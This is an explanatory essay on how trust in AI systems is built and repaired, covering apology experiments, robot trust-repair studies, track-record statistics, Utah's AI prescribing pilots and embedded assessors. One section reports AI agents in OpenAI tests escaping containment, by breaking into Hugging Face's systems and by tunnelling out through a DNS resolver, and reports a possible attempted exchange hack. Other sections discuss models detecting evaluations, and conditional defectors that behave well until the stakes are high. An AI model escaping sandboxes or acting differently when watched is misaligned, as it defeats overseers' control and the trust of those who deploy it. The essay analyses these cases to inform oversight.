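Gemini cooperated after all 30 apologies, but its partner cooperated in all eight games with compensation and only four of the 22 without. The average payment of 5 would split a penalty of 10 equally, so the partners may have been responding to fairness. In Claude's games, both sides cooperated less often with compensation (21%) than without it (56%). Mistral was the only model that also paid after mutual defection, and 70% of those games ended in mutual defection again.

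According to the signalling argument, an agent that pays 3.5 should not be planning to defect for a gain of 2, the amount a defector saved in two of the three versions of the game. Mistral nevertheless defected in 40% of the games in which it had paid after exploiting its partner. But the payment was hardly a real cost, because it changed the penalties from a round that had never taken place and had no effect on any later payoff. The experiment therefore tests how models use the language of compensation more than it tests whether costly apologies work.

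Each model also met only copies of itself, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.5 would accept an apology from Mistral. Nor can they show that apologising or paying caused what followed, because the agents chose whether to do either. A supplier deciding whether to apologise needs to know what effect the apology would have, but the purchasing agent only needs to predict whether the supplier will deliver. It can treat an apology like a witness report and record what followed earlier ones. If a supplier has apologised five times and delivered the next order only twice, the beta estimate of the probability that it will deliver after a sixth apology is 3/7, or 0.43, and the agent should not hire it just because it apologised.

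## How people regain trust in AI systems after errors

An AI system's apology can do harm if it restores a person's trust when the system hasn't changed. Suppose the company's manager is deciding whether to let the purchasing agent place orders on its own. A good order gains 10 and a bad one loses 30, so the manager's threshold for trusting the agent is a 0.75 chance of a good order, as before. The agent chooses well 70% of the time. After a bad order, it apologises and promises to be more careful, and the manager's estimate rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The manager lets it carry on, expecting to gain 2 per order, but the agent still chooses well only 70% of the time, so the company loses 2 per order on average.

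### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers of any machine should aim for trust that matches what it can do, and that more trust is an improvement only if its abilities justify it.

Besides calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches a system's capability, two finer measures of trust are resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far it attaches to particular functions or situations instead of the whole system. Suppose two-thirds of a purchasing agent's orders are for weather data, where it chooses well 90% of the time and earns an average of 6 per order. The rest are for medical data, where it chooses well 30% of the time and loses an average of 18 per order. A manager who estimates that the agent chooses well 70% of the time overall is perfectly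 calibrated, but switches it off because it loses money on average. A manager whose trust was more specific would keep it for weather data. After an error, learning where the system fails may therefore help a user more than hearing that it will do better.

### Relying too much and too little

People can trust AI systems too much or too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a form of undertrust they called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and seen it err, were less willing to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster than people who had not. This held even for those who had seen the algorithm outperform the human.

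People can also rely too much on a system after seeing it fail. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a robot guide during a staged emergency, although half of them had seen the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Language models' errors can be harder to notice because their wrong answers can read as well as their right ones. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. They relied on the model more when it explained its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanations contradicted themselves.

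These findings are compatible because the situations differ. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm's errors and could choose another forecaster. People in an emergency have little time to look for another guide, and chatbot users often never learn that an answer was wrong. So the same person may abandon a good forecasting tool after one visible error but keep believing a chatbot that gives them wrong answers every day. Methods for repairing trust don't address those unnoticed wrong answers, because they apply only to errors that people notice.

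### A robot that errs three times

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes. The robot responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four fully restored its perceived trustworthiness, which, as in research on organisations, consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’* quotes Robert's conclusion that "after three violations and repairs, trust cannot be fully restored".

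A related experiment with 100 people shows how such a test works. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude*, built a virtual warehouse in which a robot picks ten boxes, one after another. The participant compares each box's serial number with the one on a monitor and approves or rejects the box. Loading a correct box earns a point and loading a wrong one loses a point. The robot picks the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. After each mistake it does one of these:

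- It apologises for getting the wrong box.
- It denies the mistake and suggests that something else went wrong.
- It explains that the box had the wrong serial number.
- It promises to do better and get the right box next time.
- It stays silent, as a control.

In this task, participants would have been wrong to trust the robot as much as they did before its first error. The beta model's estimate is 0.75 after two correct boxes, 0.60 after the first error, 0.63 after the second and 0.64 after the third. The robot never improves, so a participant who learned only from its record would never have reason to return to 0.75. The same applies to the larger experiment if its robot was no more reliable at the end than at the start. The repairs may seem to have failed partly because people judged the robot correctly. Questionnaire scores can't show whether this happened, because participants who rate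 their trust on a scale aren't estimating how many boxes the robot will get right.

The robot's messages were also weak. Its explanation, that a box had the wrong serial number, restated the error without giving the cause. Anyone who looked at the monitor could see that its denial was false, and it broke its promise twice. The messages are a fair test of what a robot can achieve with a few stock phrases, but we learn less from them about a robot that finds its fault and describes it.

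Repairs can also affect a quality other than the one that needs restoring. *Having the Right Attitude* describes an earlier experiment in which a robot gave its co-worker the wrong box and then promised to do better. The promise restored the robot's perceived benevolence but not its perceived ability or integrity, so a worker who believed the robot meant well would still have to check every serial number. In a study by Cameron and colleagues, which Esterwood and Robert also review, an apology lowered people's opinion of a robot's performance and did not change their opinion of its integrity. An apology also confirms that the robot was at fault, as it did for the candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return.

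How well a repair worked also depended on how much people had liked the idea of working with robots beforehand. This effect was clearest after the second error and strongest for promises. Esterwood and Robert expected promises and explanations to work better on people who already liked robots, because these messages let them keep their good opinion. Only about 20 people received each message, so the details are uncertain. But any such difference is bad for calibration, since the robot was equally unreliable for everyone.

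In Safety+Health, Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before anyone tries to repair trust in it. In an account from the University of Michigan, Esterwood warns that even a robot that has learned from its mistakes may not get another chance. Robert adds that people may work around the robot and do their own jobs worse as a result. People who do this are in the same distrust trap as the purchasing agent.

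### Why the studies disagree

In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Esterwood and Robert searched for every experiment on the subject and found 22 that met their criteria. The table counts the studies that tested whether a repair worked in general.

| | Restored trust | Did not restore it | Damaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
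| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The review gives several reasons why the results may conflict. One is that apologies and promises worked better right after the error than later. Another is that explanations helped less the worse the error was, so two studies of the same explanation can get different results because one robot did more harm. The kind of violation matters when trust is broken between people, but the few robot studies that compared kinds of violation, all of which tested denials, found no significant difference.

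Doubt about the cause is probably the most useful of these reasons, because a denial can work only if people are unsure whether the robot was at fault. Denials worked in the study that described the events in audio recordings and failed in the one that showed them on video, where participants could see what the robot had done. This matches the earlier calculation for suppliers, in which a denial helped because it left the agent thinking that the accusation might be false. It also means that restoring trust through a denial is not a good result if the robot was in fact at fault.

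Small samples may explain as much of the disagreement between studies as any of these factors. Two studies reached different conclusions about whether the timing of an explanation matters. The one that found an effect had 39 participants. The other had 18, too few to rule out even a fairly large effect. If apologies always helped a little and each study had an even chance of detecting this, five studies would split three to two, one way or the other, five times out of eight. Chance could therefore explain the split over apologies, except for the study in which they did damage.

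### What a chatbot's apology can explain

Chatbots can produce better apologies than the warehouse robot's. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three types of apology in an experiment with 162 people. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added the cause of the error, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm it might have done. The chatbot apologised for one of three errors: a wrong time for a restaurant-style booking, an invented academic reference, or a suggestion that a woman interested in problem solving should consider nursing or teaching. Participants read its conversations with a fictional user, Alice, and chose between two apologies at a time. The correction that followed was always the same and always satisfied Alice.

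Participants generally preferred explanations, but after the biased career advice they preferred empathy, and after the invented reference they had no clear preference. The content of the explanations may be one reason for the difference. For the wrong time, the chatbot said it had overlooked a time zone, so a user would know what to check next time. For the invented reference, it said it generates text from patterns in its training data without verifying it, which gives users a reason to doubt all its references, including the replacement it was offering.

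Participants also rated on a seven-point scale how they would react to each error. They expected to be about equally angry and equally likely to stop using the chatbot in all three cases. But they were significantly more willing to trust its next answer after it gave the wrong time than after it invented a reference or gave biased advice. This seems reasonable, since a time zone mistake reveals less about the chatbot's other answers than a habit of inventing sources does.

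The experiment measured which apology people liked, and the one they preferred may not lead to better decisions. Alice also never encountered the same error again. None of the three apologies focused on a commitment to reform, which the philosopher Nick Smith considers a feature of a full apology. A chatbot would have trouble keeping such a commitment, because saying that it will check its references doesn't change how it produces them. Many participants seemed aware of this. When the researchers asked how responsible chatbots are for what they do, about 39% of the written answers described them as mere programs, and 31% pointed to the people who build or use them.

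Earlier studies that Ashktorab and colleagues review suggest that what makes a robot likeable after an error differs from what makes it seem competent. People found robots that apologised more likeable and were readier to use them again, but thought them more capable if they also presented a plan for correcting the error. Compensation alone could make customers more satisfied at first, but an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation did more for their trust and their willingness to return. A company that measures only satisfaction could therefore wrongly conclude that it had repaired trust.

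### How much a failure weighs

A model by Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang (2021) describes how a person's trust changes with each success and failure. It is the beta model with two adjustments. Each person has their own starting values, α and β, and their own weights for successes and failures, wₛ and w_f. A success adds wₛ to α, a failure adds w_f to β, and the person's expected trust is

α/(α + β).

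Because the model weights successes and failures separately, it can reproduce the common finding that people's trust falls further after a failure than it rises after a success. Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who worked with drones in a simulated surveillance mission. Its typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than that of the earlier methods they compared it with.

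If trust stands at p before a failure, the number of successes in a row needed to bring it back to p is

(w_f/wₛ) × p/(1 − p).

| Trust before the failure | Failures and successes weigh the same | Failures weigh three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 57 |

Weighing failures more heavily also makes people underestimate a system in the long run. If a system succeeds with probability x, and failures weigh three times as much as successes, trust eventually settles at x/(x + 3(1 − x)). For a purchasing agent that chooses well 90% of the time, trust settles at only 0.75, so the trust of a manager with these weights would never settle comfortably above the threshold, however long the agent's record. For an agent that chooses well 70% of the time, it settles at 0.44.

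Failures can deserve extra weight, for instance if a system that has just failed is likely to fail again. But a manager who weighs them three times as heavily because they cost three times as much counts the cost twice, since the 0.75 threshold already includes it. The caution about questionnaires also applies here, because a person who rates their trust at 0.75 may still expect the system to be right nine times in ten.

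The model also shows how much faster trust can recover when a manager can be sure that a repair worked. Suppose that the purchasing agent has made 100 choices, 70 good and 30 bad, before a programmer finds the fault and fixes it completely. If we ignore the starting values, a manager who weighs good and bad choices equally needs to see 20 good choices in a row before trust reaches 0.75. A manager who weighs bad choices three times as much needs to see 200. If the manager could be sure that the fix had made the old record irrelevant, the agent could start again with a newcomer's trust of 0.5 and would need only two good choices to reach 0.75.

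This gives a dishonest developer a reason to announce fixes that change nothing. A false announcement works like whitewashing, except that the system keeps its name. The manager therefore needs evidence that the system has actually changed.

### Changing what the system may do

A manager can also leave the agent as it is and restrict it. Take the agent that is good with weather data and bad with medical data. If it simply continues, the company loses an average of 2 per order. If the manager bars it from medical orders, it earns 6 on each weather order. Or suppose the faults are spread evenly and a human check costs 2 per order, passes every good choice and catches four bad ones in five. The expected value is then

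0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 3.2.

Both restrictions work without an apology and without any change in the manager's opinion of the agent.

In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people chose an imperfect algorithm's forecasts much more often if they could adjust them, even slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people may have responded partly to the feeling of control. Their greater willingness to use the algorithm was harmless when it forecast better than they did, but the same option to adjust forecasts could lead people to trust a worse system more than they should.

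OpenAI restricted its own models twice in 2026. In July, models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by stopping research runs whose models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then decided one workload at a time which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, isolated risky work more strictly and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

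On September 20, about a month after that announcement, an agent training on a search task escaped again. It used a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this suggests the August improvements were insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Its conditions for restarting were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

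The second condition matters because closing one gap may leave others, and somebody has to look for those before a model finds them. In July the models reached the internet through an internal service for installing software, and in September through the DNS resolver. The supposedly isolated environments used both services for ordinary work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards in place since then. They include training without internet access, constant attacks on the barriers by the company's own strongest models, and a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the timings of the September escape. Monitors detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours.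 The 35-second limit doesn't cover any delay before the order to stop. However, if the system detects that a model has reached the internet, it now stops the job automatically, without waiting for a person to give the order.

Steps like these can provide evidence that an apology can't. They take time and computing power, which makes them more credible than words, for the same reasons as the costly apologies discussed earlier. An inspector can also test them by ordering a halt and timing it, or by trying to get out of the sandbox. And a barrier works whatever the model is disposed to do. A promise from the model would depend on alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, and OpenAI's view is that alignment is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself during research.

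The evidence is still limited because OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Outsiders also need to know that the company has found everything that went wrong. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend as the September escape. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing such training. Written arguments would give outside reviewers something definite to check, though OpenAI says it has not yet reached its goal of matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

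Containing a model also provides little evidence of how it would behave without containment. Before release, OpenAI moves its models out of isolation and lets employees use them with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞, each move requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, and the company then relies less on containment and more on alignment and monitoring. A clean record in the sandbox is weak evidence that a model will behave well with this access, because it had few such opportunities to misbehave there.

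## What a track record shows about an AI system

A company that considers relying on an AI system usually looks at what the system has done so far. If it has done a job many times without a serious failure, the company expects it to do the next one properly. This inference is sound only under four conditions:

1. The same agent will do the next job.
2. The next job is similar to the earlier ones.
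3. The stakes are similar.
4. The agent had no reason to act differently because somebody was observing it.

### The rule of three

Suppose all four conditions hold and the system has succeeded n times without a failure. If its true failure rate is x, the chance of such a record is (1 − x)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a system has a record of n outcomes with no failures, 3/n is an upper bound on its failure rate with 95% confidence, because a system that fails more often would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean outcomes put the bound at 3%, and it takes 30,000 to reduce it to one in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

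The bound requires a longer record than the beta estimate. The purchasing agent's estimate passes 0.75 after three deliveries in a row, but the agent needs 11 before it can be 95% confident that the supplier delivers more than 75% of the time. For routine orders the estimate is the better guide, because gains on other orders make up for an occasional loss. The bound is more useful when one failure could do lasting harm.

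### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to patients who have not visited a doctor. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors check its work in three stages, described in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026). The last column of the table gives the 3/n bound if the AI makes no serious error up to that point.

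| Stage | What doctors check | Bound on serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Depends on the sample |

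Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much harm a serious error does. By the reliance rule, an AI with that error rate is worth using if an error does less than about 166 times as much harm as a correct prescription does good. At 3%, the limit is about 32 times. Both limits are probably high enough for a cream that at worst irritates the skin, but they could be far too low for isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

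A rate of 0.6% would also mean 600 serious errors among 100,000 patients. If doctors make such errors once in 1,000 prescriptions, showing that the AI is at least as safe would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error, not 500. But some patients would otherwise wait months for a dermatologist or get no treatment, so the AI may be worth using even if it is somewhat less safe than a doctor.

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and has to meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The AI can meet both of these targets and still make serious errors. Suppose it proposes a dangerous prescription for three of the first 100 patients, and the physicians stop those three and approve the other 97. No patient is harmed and the agreement rate is 97%, but the AI's serious error rate is 3%. The number of adverse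 events in the first stage therefore measures the AI and its two supervisors together. The state should also count the serious errors that physicians corrected.

In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. The state's medical licensing board challenged the pilot, but the state declined to suspend it. The state found that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care" and noted that physicians were overseeing the current phase, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Here too, the supervised record is weaker evidence of how the AI would perform without physicians overseeing it.

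Sampling in the last stage can miss rare errors. If the acne AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would miss all five in about 59% of months. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with errors that patients notice and report.

The state also gives the company a reason to find errors itself. The 12-month contract for the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. It also states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

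### Different tasks and weaker checks

A long record can contain little evidence about the task at hand. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Doctronic's AI covers 192 drugs and that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If the first 250 renewals had no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% for the whole mix of drugs, but an average of fewer than two renewals per drug is almost no evidence about any single drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so each class with no errors would have its own bound of 1.2%.

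*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of two AI agents bidding to check a financial contract holding $10 million for security holes. One has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. The other has completed only 50 debugging jobs, but also 30 security audits with an 85% success rate. A single score would favour the first agent, so Chishti and colleagues propose a separate record for each type of work, though they haven't tested the design. Even the better-qualified second agent looks like a risky choice here, because with only 30 audits on record, its true failure rate could still be about 30%.

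They would also give more weight to outcomes that somebody checked strictly. In their example, experts reviewed the audits, but only automated tests checked the debugging. The rule of three assumes that the checker notices every failure. If a check catches each failure with probability d, then n clean results bound the failure rate at only

3/(d × n).

If a test catches half of all failures, 500 clean results give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.2% instead of 0.6%. Physicians can miss errors too. The acne AI works from a questionnaire and a face scan, and a physician who sees only those won't know about a pregnancy the patient didn't mention.

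### When good conduct reveals nothing

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a supplier is a conditional defector, which behaves perfectly on small orders and cheats on large ones. Otherwise it is honest and always delivers. Both types deliver every small order, so after any number of small orders the chance that the supplier is a conditional defector is

(0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1,

the same as before the first one.

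| Small orders, all delivered | Beta estimate | Bound on failures with small orders | Chance that it cheats on a large order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.03% | 10% |

The purchasing agent considers a large order that gains it 100 if delivered and loses it 3,000 if not. If it uses the beta estimate after 1,000 small orders, it expects to gain about 97. The true chance of delivery is 0.9, so it should expect to lose 210.

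The opportunist that delivered 89 orders before it started to cheat was just as hard to identify. A faulty system with no intent to cheat can build up the same perfect record. An ordering program with a bug that affects only amounts above $1 million would do so, and so would an AI model that makes mistakes only in unusually long tasks.

A record becomes informative again if a conditional defector imitates a reliable system imperfectly. If the defector also fails on 1% of small orders, 100 clean orders lower the probability that the system is one from 10% to 3.9%, and 500 lower it to 0.07%. For a perfect imitator, the buyer needs other evidence, such as how the developer built the system or how similar systems behaved when the stakes were high.

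### Updates

An update puts a new agent behind an old name, which is the reverse of whitewashing. Suppose a system has handled 500 cases without an error when its developer replaces the model, and the new model then handles 50 more without one. All 550 cases together give an upper bound of about 0.5% on the error rate, but the new model's own 50 give 6%. The new model's true error rate may be closer to 0.5% if the update was small, but users often can't tell how much has changed. If the developer updates the model every month and it handles 100 cases a month, no version's own record can give a bound below 3%.

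Utah's agreement with Nolla Health requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal, which includes its safety protocol. That clause covers a new model only if the proposal specifies which model is used. A stricter contract could specify the model version and restart the first stage whenever the company changed it.

Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on all the old cases, which can take hours instead of months. If its answers are as good as the old version's, much of the old record carries over. But the rerun can't reveal a fault that none of the old cases would trigger, and if the developer has used the same cases to improve the model, the results will make it look better than it is.

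### Copies

Copies of one model can build up a record quickly, since 1,000 copies doing ten jobs each produce 10,000 outcomes in the time one copy needs for ten. But those outcomes may not be independent. Suppose a purchasing agent uses five suppliers that run on the same model and process the same public data each day, so they all deliver or all fail together. After 100 days without a failure, the agent has 500 deliveries on record, but they provide only as much information as 100 independent deliveries. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore 3%, not the 0.6% that 500 independent deliveries would give.

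When copies share only some of their faults, a standard correction gives the effective number of outcomes:

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of copies that face each case and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 500 outcomes, five copies and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 167 and the bound is 1.8%.

Shared faults also make backups less useful. If five suppliers each fail one day in ten, independently of one another, all five fail together once in 100,000 days on average. If they are copies with exactly the same faults, all five fail together one day in ten. An AI auditor may miss the faults of the system it checks if both run on the same model.

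### Raising the stakes in steps

If low stakes reveal too little, a buyer can increase them gradually. Suppose the 10% chance of a conditional defector is split evenly among five kinds, which start cheating at orders of $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. A buyer that starts with a $1 million order has an expected loss of $100,000 from cheating. A buyer that tries each size in turn and leaves after the first failure has an expected loss of

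0.02 × ($100 + $1,000 + $10,000 + $100,000 + $1,000,000) = $22,222.

By the time it places the largest order, the chance of being cheated has fallen from 10% to 2.2%.

This works only if conditional defectors have different limits and don't plan ahead. A defector that foresees the larger orders can behave well until the last one, like a seller who builds a good reputation in order to exploit it later. The chance that it cheats on the $1 million order is then still 10%, whatever happened on the smaller ones. Some jobs have no safe smaller version. For example, an AI system that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor can practise only on simulated emergencies.

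Utah's stages increase the AI's independence but leave the type of patient and treatment the same. Passing them would therefore be evidence that the AI can prescribe acne creams without supervision, but weak evidence that it can prescribe riskier drugs.

### Real use and unannounced checks

Models can have reason to behave differently under observation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such suspicion makes a test misleading only if it changes the model's behaviour and the model is less suspicious in real use. A model that always thinks it may be in a test has no special reason to behave better during one.

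One remedy is to collect records from real use. OpenAI monitors its models while its own staff use them, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such records contain real tasks but few cases where a model could do great harm, and a serious failure may already have caused harm by the time it appears in them.

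An unannounced check can present a high-stakes case without the danger, for example by placing a fake $1 million order. Its value depends on how often the trustee recognises it. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a conditional defector, and that it cheats on a large order unless it realises that the order is a check. To reduce the 10% to 1%, the buyer needs this many checks without a failure:

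| Share of checks it recognises | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 95% | 47 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

The calculation assumes that a model recognises each check independently. In practice, it may recognise several for the same reason, such as inconsistent tool responses or data. A realistic fake order also takes a lot of work to build, and a buyer can't safely reuse it if descriptions of it end up in a later model's training data.

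### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can examine more than a model's behaviour if a company lets them see its incident reports, training methods and internal data. Suppose an assessor recognises a conditional defector half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the assessor finds nothing, the 10% chance that the model is a conditional defector falls to 5.3%, a reduction that no number of successes at low stakes could have produced.

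In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-level access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes their access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say whether it considers the redactions justified. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including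 METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from models that speed up AI research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement makes METR's agreement on the level of risk more informative, since an assessor that always agreed with the company would add no information.

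Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, however. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR did list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The work included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

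*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have a regulator's legal powers behind them and METR does not. This matters most for stopping dangerous work, since an assessor can provide evidence without being able to give orders. But an assessor that can lose its access may hesitate to publish bad news, so readers should discount its reassurances somewhat.

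EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important, as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second assessor check the first one's findings. Until such tests are available, readers have to judge an assessment with redacted evidence largely by the assessor's track record.
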